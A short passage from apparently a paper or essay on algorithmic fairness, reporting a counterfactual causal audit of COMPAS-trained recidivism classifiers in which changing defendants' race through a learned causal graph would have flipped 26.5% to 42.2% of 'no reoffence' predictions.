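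However, no experiment on perceived race can replace a causal audit. The classifiers that Valério and colleagues trained on the COMPAS data did not use race as an input, so changing only the recorded race would not have changed any decision. But in their counterfactual audit with a restricted causal order, changing race also changed features such as prior convictions. Among white defendants whom the classifiers predicted would not reoffend, between 26.5% and 42.2%, depending on the classifier, would have received the opposite prediction had they been African-American. These percentages depend on the learned graphs, unlike the result for recorded race.
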